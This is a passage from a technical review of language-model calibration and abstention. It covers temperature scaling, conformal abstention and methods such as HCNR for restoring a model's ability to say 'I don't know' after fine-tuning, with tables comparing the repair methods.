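| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.1 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| LoRA | 1.7 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 0.9 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| He and colleagues' method | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| The same with label smoothing | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

All the methods that preserved pretrained features improved calibration on unfamiliar data, but only the output penalty greatly improved it on paraphrases. In the later results on factual forgetting, output penalties also protected more than weight penalties. The method from He and colleagues lowered accuracy on familiar data by less than 1 point. LoRA lowered it by up to 4 points, and on the third task it raised ECE on familiar data from 1.4 to 5.1.

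The main difference from self-distillation is the text used to penalise drift. Kaplan and colleagues use the new training examples, while He and colleagues use general text that needs no labels. A trainer could try the same penalty on a current chat model, using ordinary prompts unrelated to the new data. The 2023 results support this only indirectly, because they come from small classifiers that choose among a few labels.

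### Whether better confidence brings back abstention

None of these experiments measured whether a model says "I don't know", and several ruled that answer out. Xiao and colleagues told the Llama-family models to reply with a single letter, and He and colleagues' classifiers could only choose a label. *Confident in a Confidence Score* removed TruthfulQA questions whose correct answer was that the model can't answer. In Xie and colleagues' DPO training, the rejected response to maths and trivia questions was an empty reply, so the model learned to prefer answering to saying nothing.

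Calibration training could weaken abstention. CFT trains a model on thousands of questions that all have answers, which on the behavioural account teaches it to answer every question. Its probabilities could become more accurate while it stops saying when it doesn't know. A trainer who uses CFT on a chat model should run the abstention tests before and after, and could add some unanswerable questions with suitable replies to the training data.

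Xie and colleagues tested whether a system could act on the improved confidence. Their system looked up extra text for a trivia question whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a look-up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could choose almost any level of caution. A developer could also use the threshold to withhold answers, but both uses require the model's token probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide.

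## Rescaling confidence after training with a temperature

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence values of an overconfident trained model with a single number, without retraining the model or changing its weights. It requires the model's output scores and a set of questions with known answers.

### Fitting the temperature

A model gives each possible answer a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a positive number *T*:

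*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ / *T*)

Here *z*ⱼ is the score of option *j*, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a model gives four options the scores 2, 0, 0 and 0. At *T* = 1, the top option gets a probability of 7.39 / 10.39, or 0.71. At *T* = 2, the scaled scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the top option gets 2.72 / 5.72, or 0.48.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced this method for calibrating neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They chose the *T* that minimised the log loss, the average of −ln(probability of the correct answer), on labelled examples held out of training. If the model above gave those scores on 100 questions and got 48 right, the best *T* would be about 2, because the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy.

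On one image classifier with 100 categories, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 numbers instead of one, raised ECE to 0.255 by overfitting the held-out examples. On a classifier of news articles, temperature scaling helped less, cutting ECE from 0.080 to 0.041.

The fit is easy to compute. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the log loss has a single lowest point as long as the model gets at least one held-out question wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and the fit makes the model completely certain of every answer. This can easily happen with a small set. A model that is right 95% of the time will answer 20 questions without a mistake about 36% of the time. Requiring *T* to be at least 1 prevents the fit from adding confidence. Mattei and Loureiro also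 show that a trainer who has only the probabilities can use their logarithms in place of the scores and get the same result.

Some researchers instead choose the *T* with the lowest ECE. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) did this for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude and got *T* = 3.3, which means the original model was far too confident. ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers, so log loss is the safer default.

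### What a temperature can't change

Rescaling never changes the top answer, so a model that always picks the most probable token won't start to abstain.

In sampling, however, a higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. If a reply starts with a street number 90% of the time and with "I", as in "I don't know", 10% of the time, then at *T* = 2 the share starting with "I" rises to 25%. But the same change makes the model give its best answer less often on questions it can answer correctly. A developer should therefore use the fitted temperature to compute confidence, and set the temperature for generating text separately.

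With two options, rescaling also can't change which questions the model is more confident about, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores and rescaling divides every gap by *T*. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested this on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE of a 31-billion-weight Gemma model but hardly changed its AUROC or that of Qwen2.5-72B.

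With more than two options, rescaling can change how the questions rank by confidence. An example is the question above and a second one whose options score 0.7, 0, −9 and −9.

| Scores | Top option at *T* = 1 | Top option at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 0.7, 0, −9, −9 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The model is more confident about the first question before rescaling and about the second afterward. As *T* rises, three competing answers to the first question gain probability, while only one competing answer to the second is close enough to the top answer to gain much. A system that withholds its least confident answers would therefore withhold a different answer after rescaling, so a tester should measure AUROC again.

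### How well one temperature works on new questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) adjusted the temperature of a chat model that reinforcement learning from human feedback had left badly calibrated. Using a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed the problem on several of them. The paper warned that more intensive training might distort confidence in ways a temperature can't repair.

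Xiao and colleagues mainly compared calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), described in the previous section, with temperature scaling. They chose *T* by minimising ECE. The table gives results on the three question collections used for calibration and on ARC-Challenge, which was held out. Class-wise ECE measures calibration across every answer option, not just the chosen one. Each cell gives the results for the original model, temperature scaling and CFT, in that order.

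| Model | ECE, familiar collections | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Class-wise ECE, familiar collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.113 / 0.024 | 0.121 / 0.068 / 0.069 | 0.095 / 0.034 / 0.058 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.060 / 0.038 | 0.085 / 0.022 / 0.033 | 0.098 / 0.049 / 0.058 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.067 / 0.054 | 0.133 / 0.116 / 0.023 | 0.087 / 0.036 / 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.080 / 0.065 | 0.132 / 0.099 / 0.042 | 0.091 / 0.040 / 0.071 |

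Temperature scaling helped in every case and did better than CFT on class-wise ECE for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, it matched CFT for Llama and beat it for Vicuna. Because it takes little compute, a trainer should try it before any calibration training.

Temperature scaling is weakest on new questions. For OLMo 2 on ARC-Challenge, it lowered ECE only from 0.133 to 0.116, while CFT lowered it to 0.023. A possible reason is that OLMo 2 has an error besides overconfidence, such as a preference for certain letters, which one temperature can't remove. If a model with four options is simply too confident in whichever one it picks, its class-wise ECE should be about half its ordinary ECE, as it was for Llama on this test (0.065 and 0.121). For OLMo 2, both were 0.133.

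*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) treats this as a general problem. It describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset, possibly because the fit picks up peculiarities of the calibration questions. It proposes learning the temperature and the model's weights together, to try to find an equally good model for which one temperature works on every dataset. This requires training the model again, and avoiding that is the main attraction of temperature scaling.

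### Temperatures that depend on the input

Two methods from 2024 replace the single temperature with a predicted one. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS), which adds one small network layer to the model. The layer uses the model's final internal activations to predict a separate temperature for each token, which rescales the scores at that position without changing greedy answers.

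The added layer trains on ordinary instruction data, with a loss that depends on whether the model's top token matches the next token in the written response:

- if it matches, the loss is (1 − α) × −ln(probability of that token)
- if it doesn't, the loss is α times the average of −ln(probability) over the whole vocabulary, which pushes the probabilities towards an even spread

The main experiments set α to 0.5. The table shows ECE with no calibration, with one temperature and with ATS.

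| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.298 / 0.270 / 0.125 | 0.221 / 0.187 / 0.069 | 0.507 / 0.492 / 0.197 |
| Qwen Chat 7B | 0.141 / 0.093 / 0.050 | 0.272 / 0.269 / 0.254 | 0.372 / 0.313 / 0.165 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.228 / 0.175 / 0.092 | 0.150 / 0.065 / 0.061 | 0.484 / 0.443 / 0.192 |

Adaptive temperature scaling (ATS) had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in all nine comparisons, although none of the test questions resembled its training data. But the comparison puts the single temperature at a disadvantage, because Xie, Chen and colleagues also fitted it on instruction data. Most tokens in a long response are wording rather than facts, so the fitted temperature depends little on the model's confidence in its answers. Guo and colleagues' procedure would instead fit the temperature on labelled questions of the kind the model will face.

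Much of the gain also seems to come from the new loss rather than from having many temperatures. On MMLU with the smaller Llama model, ATS trained with ordinary log loss had an ECE of 0.226, not far below the 0.270 from a single temperature. The new loss reduced it to 0.125. However, α in the new loss shifts the overall level of confidence, and raising it to 0.6 improved calibration on MMLU but worsened it on TriviaQA.

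A lower ECE didn't always mean more useful confidence. For the 13B model on TriviaQA, ATS had a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature but a worse Brier score, 0.200 against 0.185. The model also scored 0.200 without any calibration.

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose a temperature for a new task when a developer has questions but no answers. The method trains a small network on several tasks that do have labelled answers. For the new task, the network predicts a temperature from the model's internal representation of each question, and the average of these predictions becomes the temperature for the whole task. Training mildly favours temperatures near 1, which keeps the predictions from becoming extreme.

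Thermometer slows the model by only about 0.5%. A version trained on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-weight model. Shen, Das and colleagues found that one temperature per dataset worked better than one per question. Thermometer still needs labelled data from tasks similar to the new one.

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) fits a temperature without labels for image classifiers that become overconfident as they adapt to each test image. The temperature brings the adapted model's confidence back to its level before adaptation, when the model was well calibrated. The same method might work for a fine-tuned language model if the trainer kept the original and it was well calibrated. But if fine-tuning has made the model more accurate on the questions where the two are compared, matching the old confidence would leave it underconfident.

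### Confidence in free-text answers

In free text, no single token's probability measures confidence in the whole answer. The first token may be "The", and its probability doesn't indicate whether the rest is right.

Combining token probabilities into one confidence score can also mislead. Suppose a ten-token sentence has nine tokens of wording with a probability of 0.99 each and a place name with 0.3. The average probability, the measure used with ATS, is 0.92, and the geometric mean, another common choice, is 0.88. Both are too high, because whether the sentence is correct depends on the place name. The product of all ten is 0.27, which is about right here, but a product shrinks as sentences get longer, even when every fact is certain. It also gives the probability of only one wording of the answer.

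One solution is to turn the question into a choice between a few tokens. P(True) does this, and a trainer can fit a temperature to it in the usual way. Thermometer similarly handles free text by mapping it to a task with a single next token.

The other solution is to measure confidence by agreement between samples and apply the temperature during sampling. If a model gives one place a probability of 97% and another 3%, ten samples at *T* = 1 will all name the first place 74% of the time, so the model will usually look certain. At *T* = 2 the probabilities become 85% and 15%, and all ten samples name the first place only 20% of the time. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fitted a single temperature for this purpose. This improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones,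 and did better than more complicated methods that adjust individual tokens.

A higher temperature doesn't always make whole answers more varied. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two tokens. If it starts with the slightly more probable first token, the second is uncertain. If it starts with the less probable one, the second is almost certain. Raising the temperature makes the model choose the less probable first token more often, so over part of the temperature range, whole answers become more predictable. They leave open whether this matters in real language models, but it is a reason to test a sampling temperature on complete answers.

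### Turning confidence into abstention

A system that withholds answers below a confidence threshold needs the right threshold, which depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns nothing. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

*p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. More generally, if a right answer earns *a*, a wrong one loses *b* and an abstention earns *c*, the threshold is (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b*).

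The rule works only if the model is right 75% of the time when its confidence is 0.75. The table shows what happens to three groups of 100 questions when confidence and accuracy don't match.

| Confidence | Accuracy | What the system does | Points | Points with accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60% | Answers | −60 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 90% | Abstains | 0 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 30% | Abstains | 0 | 0 |

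The first and third groups are equally overconfident, but only the first group's overconfidence loses points, because its confidence and accuracy lie on opposite sides of the threshold. ECE counts both gaps equally, so a developer who already knows the threshold should also compare models by the points they earn at that threshold.

When there are only two options, rescaling has the same effect as moving the threshold. At *T* = 2, a rescaled confidence of 0.75 corresponds to an original confidence of 0.90, so the developer could skip rescaling and withhold every answer with an original confidence below 0.90. But the developer would then have to find a new threshold each time the penalty changed, whereas a fitted temperature works for any penalty.

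Some hosted models provide no token probabilities, so developers have to rely on the confidence the model states in words. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on PopQA in *I-CALM*. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. Keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence, 56% of the total, reduced the share of wrong answers to 32%. Under the scoring rule above, those answers would still lose an average of about 0.3 points each, so a developer with that penalty would need a much stricter cut-off.

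I-CALM itself puts the payoffs in the prompt, asks for a confidence value, adds some principles about truthfulness, and lets the model decide whether to answer. With payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.7. GPT-5 mini again answered 56% of the questions and got 35.5% of them wrong, slightly worse than with the simple cut-off. Across the three models tested, though, I-CALM was better on average at abstaining on questions the model would have got wrong.

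### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods use past results to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to abstention. The developer decides what share of questions the system should answer. The model then answers *n* calibration questions, and each answer gets an uncertainty score. To answer half of all questions with *n* = 999, the developer sets the cut-off at the 500th lowest score. The system abstains on a new question if its answer scores above the cut-off.

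The first guarantee concerns how often the system answers. If the target share is *s*, the probability of answering a new question lies between *s* and *s* + 1/(*n* + 1), here between 50% and 50.1%. The second concerns how often those answers are right:

P(correct, given an answer) ≥ *k* / (*s* + 1/(*n* + 1)) × *c*/*n*

Here *c* is the number of calibration questions the model got right, and *k* is roughly the share of those that fall below the cut-off. Suppose the model got 600 right, and 420 of them are among the 500 it would have answered. Then *k* is 420/601 and the bound is 0.84, the same as the model's accuracy on those 500 questions (420/500). So the developer sets how often the system answers, and the correctness guarantee then depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

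The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses only their order. The guarantees do rest on several assumptions:

- The calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter.
- No two questions have the same uncertainty score.
- The model always gives the same answer to the same question, which rules out random sampling.

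Another weakness of the guarantee on correctness is that it treats the accuracy on the calibration questions, *c*/*n*, as the model's true accuracy, when it is only an estimate. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 999 questions and about 5 with 100. With few labelled questions, the bound is better read as an estimate than as a strict minimum. Both guarantees also hold only on average over all questions, so the system can do much worse on one subject.

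The simplest uncertainty score is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Xu and colleagues built a better one from the model's internal activations. It measures how strongly the feed-forward blocks, which seem to store facts, change the model's representation as it answers. On Natural Questions, with the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, this score had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.68 for perplexity. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the two were nearly equal, at 0.72 and 0.71.

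With this score, the answers the system gave were right 75.0% of the time on average across six datasets. Under the scoring rule above, answering at that accuracy scores the same as abstaining. The score also needs far more labelled data than a temperature. Building it used 80% of each dataset, and setting the cut-off used only 10%. The labelled data has to come from the kind of questions users will ask.

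## Repairing abstention after a fine-tune has damaged it

A trainer may discover only after fine-tuning that a model has stopped saying "I don't know". If the original weights are still available, the trainer can train the model briefly on abstentions or move some of its weights back to their earlier values. The difficulty of either repair depends on whether the model can still distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

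### Whether recognition survives fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can reduce abstention without erasing a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, until it abstained much less. They then trained it on refusal-aware data, in which "I don't know" is the target for questions the model can't answer. Abstention rebounded after about 60 training steps, which seems too few for the model to relearn which questions it can answer.

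But 60 steps may be enough to teach a model to decline more often in general. In the main results, retraining of this kind raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.5% to 68.6%, but the refusal gap shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. The retrained model declined many more of both the questions it should decline and those it should answer, so the recovery in F1 is weak evidence that it can tell them apart.

Shi and colleagues' classifiers, trained on the model's activations for FalseQA questions, provide better evidence. Classifiers trained on the fine-tuned model separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. Those trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had therefore hardly changed how the activations encode whatever the classifiers detect.

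They may partly be detecting how the questions are worded. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on word frequencies alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and differ in style. Fine-tuning doesn't change a question's wording, so a classifier that relies on wording could keep working even if the model could no longer distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. FalseQA should have fewer such cues, because its answerable and unanswerable questions follow the same templates, but Shi and colleagues' main results include no word-frequency baseline.

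Wording doesn't fully explain the classifiers' success on SelfAware. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word frequencies could predict, classifiers still scored 0.81 to 0.92. But classifiers trained on the full SelfAware activations were close to chance on maths problems that lacked a necessary quantity, so success on one kind of unanswerable question doesn't reliably predict success on another.

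### Why the plots could disagree with the classifiers

Shen and colleagues found signs that the model had lost its ability to recognize what it didn't know. In the original Llama, final-layer activations for well-known facts were clearly separate from those for questions about invented authors. After full fine-tuning on the invented contracts, the two groups overlapped, although the model had learned nothing about those authors.

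Their plots use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They fitted these directions to 187 questions about imaginary things, such as the rules of an invented sport. The axes therefore show how those questions differ from one another, which may not be what separates known from unknown. A classifier can also use dimensions that the plots leave out.

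The choice of layer also matters because the final layer directly determines the next-token scores. If a model starts every reply with an answer, its final activations for known and unknown questions may look alike even though its middle layers still separate them. Shen and colleagues also plotted the other layers, but they fitted the axes in the same way.

Fine-tuning had also damaged the models' abstention to different degrees. The contract model no longer abstained on any of the imaginary questions, while the HotpotQA model still declined about half of FalseQA's unanswerable ones. The ability to recognize unanswerable questions might survive the milder fine-tune but not the harsher one.

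### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would use one badly damaged model, such as the contract model, and questions whose wording doesn't reveal which ones the model can answer. The tester could use questions of a single form, such as "Where is Benedict located?", and sort them by whether the original model can answer them. The tester would then try two sets of classifiers on the fine-tuned model's activations, one trained on the original model's activations and one trained on the fine-tuned model's. If only the second set works, fine-tuning has changed how the model encodes the distinction between questions it can and can't answer. If both sets fail at every layer, that distinction has probably gone, at least in a form that a simple classifier can find.

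Even a successful classifier wouldn't show that the signal can still control the output. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking how the replies change. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B, using questions paired with passages. It computed directions by subtracting the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones. The most effective directions lay near the middle layers. Adding such a direction strongly enough made the model abstain in 96% of cases, while removing it pushed the model to answer even when the passage lacked the answer.

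Adding the same direction to every question can't test recognition, because it pushes known and unknown questions alike towards abstention. A better test would amplify whatever difference the fine-tuned model still has:

*h*′ = *h* + α × (*v* · *h* − *m*) × *v*

Here *h* is the model's activation for a question, *v* is the direction found in the original model, scaled to length 1, *m* is the average of *v* · *h* over all the test questions, and α sets the strength. If the damaged model still distinguishes known from unknown questions along this direction, it should abstain more on unknown questions and less on known ones. If it doesn't, the refusal gap should stay the same. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report a test like this on a damaged model.

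### How HCNR restores part of the original model

Shi and colleagues' repair, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), assumes that fine-tuning damaged only the model's ability to express uncertainty. A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix. HCNR changes about 20% of the weights without further training. It needs the original and fine-tuned weights, 128 refusal-aware examples and 128 examples of the new task.

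HCNR first estimates how much each neuron matters for abstention. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by small amounts δᵢ, the loss on the refusal-aware examples changes by roughly

Δ*L* ≈ ½ Σ *H*ᵢⱼ × δᵢ × δⱼ

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the original weights. The full matrix is too large to compute for a whole model. HCNR replaces it with the diagonal of the Fisher information, which is also the importance measure in EWC:

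*s* = average of (∂*L*/∂*w*)²

A neuron scores highly if small changes to its weights strongly affect the loss. The derivation assumes that fine-tuning shifts all weights randomly and by similar amounts. Real fine-tuning pushes weights in consistent directions, so the score is only a rough guide.

Shen and colleagues provide some independent evidence that such scores are informative. When they used sparse training without SEAT's output penalty, freezing a random 80% of the weights gave valid abstentions in 80.6% of replies. Freezing the 80% with the highest Fisher scores for abstention raised this to 90.5%. However, they estimated those scores on the same questions they used for the test.

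HCNR computes a second score on the new task and combines the two into a priority:

*r* = *s*(abstention) × ln(*s*(abstention) / *s*(task))

A neuron that scores 4 for abstention and 1 for the task gets a priority of 5.5. One that scores 6 for both gets 0, because restoring it could harm the task as much as it helps abstention. HCNR selects the half of the neurons in each layer with the highest priority.

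HCNR then measures how far fine-tuning moved the selected neurons, relative to their original size, and keeps only those in the 40% of layers where they moved most. Half the neurons in 40% of the layers make up the 20% that HCNR returns to their original values. The rest keep their fine-tuned values.

The restored neurons now have to work with others that have changed. To reduce the mismatch, HCNR adjusts the restored weights so that each layer's output on the refusal-aware examples stays close to the original model's. For a weight *k* that keeps its fine-tuned value, the adjustment is

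*c* = (*w*ₖ(fine-tuned) − *w*ₖ(original)) / [*H*⁻¹]ₖₖ × (column *k* of *H*⁻¹)

This *H* is the Hessian of the difference between the two outputs and reflects which of a layer's inputs tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two weights feed the same output, their inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and fine-tuning raised the first weight by 0.2. Lowering the second by 0.18 cancels most of the effect, cutting the average squared error from 0.04 to 0.0076.

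The paper's notation leaves unclear what the index in this objective runs over. If it runs over rows, each output depends only on its own row, so adjusting a restored row can't correct an error in another. The formula makes sense if the index runs over a layer's inputs instead. Anyone reimplementing HCNR first has to determine which is meant.

Shi and colleagues tested the components separately on the HotpotQA model. The table gives average F1 and refusal gap over five sets of unanswerable questions.

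| Neurons restored | Compensation | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (damaged model) | No | 52.0% | 31.1 points | 30.7% |
| Random | No | 54.2% | 23.0 points | 29.7% |
| Chosen by HCNR | No | 66.0% | 33.1 points | 30.4% |
| Random | Yes | 65.4% | 36.3 points | 29.6% |
| Chosen for abstention only | Yes | 70.4% | 33.2 points | 28.3% |
| Chosen by HCNR | Yes | 72.8% | 42.6 points | 30.3% |

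Without compensation, restoring the neurons HCNR selects widened the gap by only 2 points. Restoring random neurons with compensation widened it more, so "honesty-critical neurons" may be too strong a name for the selected ones. The compensation works by matching the original model's layer outputs. Matching outputs also worked better than keeping weights near their old values among the preventive methods.

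### What the repaired model does

HCNR raised F1 on all five sets, but the baseline for comparison is the F1 of a model that always abstains, which depends on the share of unanswerable questions. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* reports that this share is half in FalseQA and RefuNQ and almost exactly half in NEC, its own set of questions about invented animals, foods, medicines and the like. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) gives 49.9% for KUQ. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) reports 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions in SelfAware. A model that always abstains would therefore get an F1 of about 67% on FalseQA, RefuNQ, NEC and KUQ, and 47% on SelfAware.

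F1 and the refusal gap together determine both abstention rates. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the rate on unanswerable ones is

*u* = F1 × (1 − gap) / (2 × (1 − F1))

and the rate on answerable ones is *u* minus the gap. For the repaired model on FalseQA, *u* is 0.683 × 0.824 / (2 × 0.317), or 89%, and the rate on answerable questions is 71%. The table gives the HotpotQA model's results before and after repair, with rates calculated in this way (adjusted for SelfAware's class balance).

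| Test set | F1 | Refusal gap | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5% → 68.3% | 23.3 → 17.6 | 50% → 89% | 26% → 71% | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| NEC | 35.5% → 71.9% | 13.8 → 35.8 | 24% → 82% | 10% → 46% | 0.6 → 1.0 |
| RefuNQ | 32.4% → 71.7% | 17.1 → 38.0 | 20% → 79% | 3% → 41% | 1.1 → 1.0 |
| KUQ | 68.5% → 82.9% | 50.1 → 62.0 | 54% → 92% | 4% → 30% | 1.8 → 1.9 |
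| SelfAware | 67.0% → 69.4% | 51.1 → 59.8 | 56% → 93% | 5% → 33% | 1.8 → 1.9 |

The repaired model declines 30–71% of the answerable questions, up from 3–26%. On FalseQA, its F1 is less than 2 points above that of a model that never answers. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions may be appropriate, because the model may not know many of the answers in RefuNQ. The chat versions of Llama 2 answered only 33–46% of RefuNQ's answerable questions correctly. This explanation is less plausible for NEC, whose answerable questions concern real animals, foods and sports.

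The last column separates caution from discrimination. It uses a measure from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*u*) − Φ⁻¹(*a*)

where *a* is the abstention rate on answerable questions and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model only becomes more willing to abstain, both rates rise but *d*′ stays the same, provided that its tendency to abstain follows normal curves of equal width for the two kinds of question. On four of the five sets, *d*′ hardly changed. HCNR seems mainly to have made the model more cautious, and the model fine-tuned on MedMCQA's medical exam questions shows much the same pattern.

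This partly supports Shi and colleagues' account, because the damaged model could already tell the two kinds of question apart about as well as the repaired one but abstained too rarely. The exception is NEC, which may be the most relevant of the five sets for a model trained on new names because it depends on recognising an unfamiliar name. None of the sets tests abstention on ordinary factual questions that this particular model can't answer. RefuNQ probably includes some, but it labels them answerable, so abstaining on them lowers the scores.

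HotpotQA accuracy fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%, and MedMCQA accuracy stayed at 10.3%. But this kind of test can miss over-abstention. Shi and colleagues' replay model, which abstained on nearly all of FalseQA, declined about 93% of the answerable questions across the five sets and still scored 29.2% on HotpotQA. It may have learned to answer HotpotQA-style questions and decline nearly everything else.

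Shi and colleagues summarise their results by saying that HCNR recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty. The natural way to calculate such a share is

(repaired score − damaged score) / (original score − damaged score)

but the main results don't include the original model's score. F1 rose by 20.9 points on average for the HotpotQA model. If that were 33.25% of the loss, the original model's F1 would have been about 115%, which is impossible. The same calculation gives 105% for the medical model. The figure covers four tasks and five model families, so these two cases can't show how Shi and colleagues arrived at it. It could be an average increase relative to the damaged model, which was 40% and 28% in these two cases. Either way, it doesn't mean that a user gets back a third of the abstentions that fine-tuning removed.

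### Compared with retraining

Shi and colleagues compared HCNR with three ways of retraining the damaged model. Refusal-aware retraining uses ordinary SFT, and the DPO version adds preference training after one epoch of SFT. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines the supervised and preference losses, so it needs no separate SFT stage. The table shows averages over the five sets for the HotpotQA model, again with calculated abstention rates.

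| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy | Extra examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 41% | 10% | 31.1 points | 30.7% | – | – |
| Refusal-aware retraining | 91% | 58% | 33.4 points | 27.1% | 5,000 | 8.8 min |
| DPO | 90% | 53% | 37.4 points | 29.0% | 5,000 | 42.8 min |
| ORPO | 78% | 39% | 39.9 points | 29.6% | 9,000 | 31.0 min |
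| HCNR | 87% | 44% | 42.6 points | 30.3% | 256 | 3.9 min |

HCNR had the widest gap and lost the least accuracy on the task. Its speed matters little, since even the slowest alternative takes 43 minutes on one GPU. But it needs only 256 examples, which is an advantage because building refusal-aware data requires testing what the model knows.

The methods differ less in how well the resulting models distinguish the two kinds of question than in refusal gap. The average *d*′ is 1.2 for the damaged model and for refusal-aware retraining, 1.1 for ORPO, and 1.3 for DPO and HCNR. Much of the difference in refusal gap therefore comes from how cautious each method made the model. ORPO may be the better choice where needless abstentions are a serious problem, because its model abstains less often on answerable questions.

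Retraining can also leave the gap narrower than before. For the medical model, the gap was 34.6 points before repair, 23.7 after refusal-aware retraining and 29.6 after DPO. ORPO widened it to 44.0 points, close to HCNR's 46.2. Putting examples of abstention in the prompt, which requires no training, narrowed the gap for both models, from 31.1 to 14.3 points for the HotpotQA model. Shi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had weakened the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

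Their comparison leaves out simpler ways of moving weights back, such as averaging the original and fine-tuned weights. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Bao, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) presents SPACE, which repairs weights without any data by undoing the part of the update that lies along each original matrix's strongest input directions. It calibrates the geometry of the weights, not the model's confidence. A trainer who has both sets of weights can try averaging them, which takes very little computation, and then measure abstention on answerable and unanswerable questions before considering HCNR.

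## Whether the protection survives later updates

Companies often fine-tune a model more than once. A model that learns this year's contracts will probably have to learn next year's, and each new round of training can damage abstention and calibration again. Nearly all the results so far come from models tested right after the training or repair, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

### Four tests of durability

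| Test | What happens to the model | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | More epochs on the same data | Much of the work on factual forgetting and on confidence during SFT |
| One later fine-tune | A single round of training on unrelated data | SEAT, HCNR, and a study that trained abstention and then harm refusal |
| A series of updates | Many rounds or many edits, one after another | Two preprints from 2026, which measure confidence and not "I don't know" |
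| Changed knowledge | New or deleted facts, so the right response to some questions changes | Work on knowledge editing and unlearning |

Most papers measure only longer training or one later fine-tune. Forgetting of facts seems to level off with longer training. Gekhman and colleagues' models forgot old facts as they learned new ones, and Kaplan and colleagues found that this forgetting levelled off once the model had learned the new facts. Confidence is less stable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that how well confidence ranks answers can shift sharply from one epoch to the next. Neither result is enough to predict the effect of training on a different dataset.

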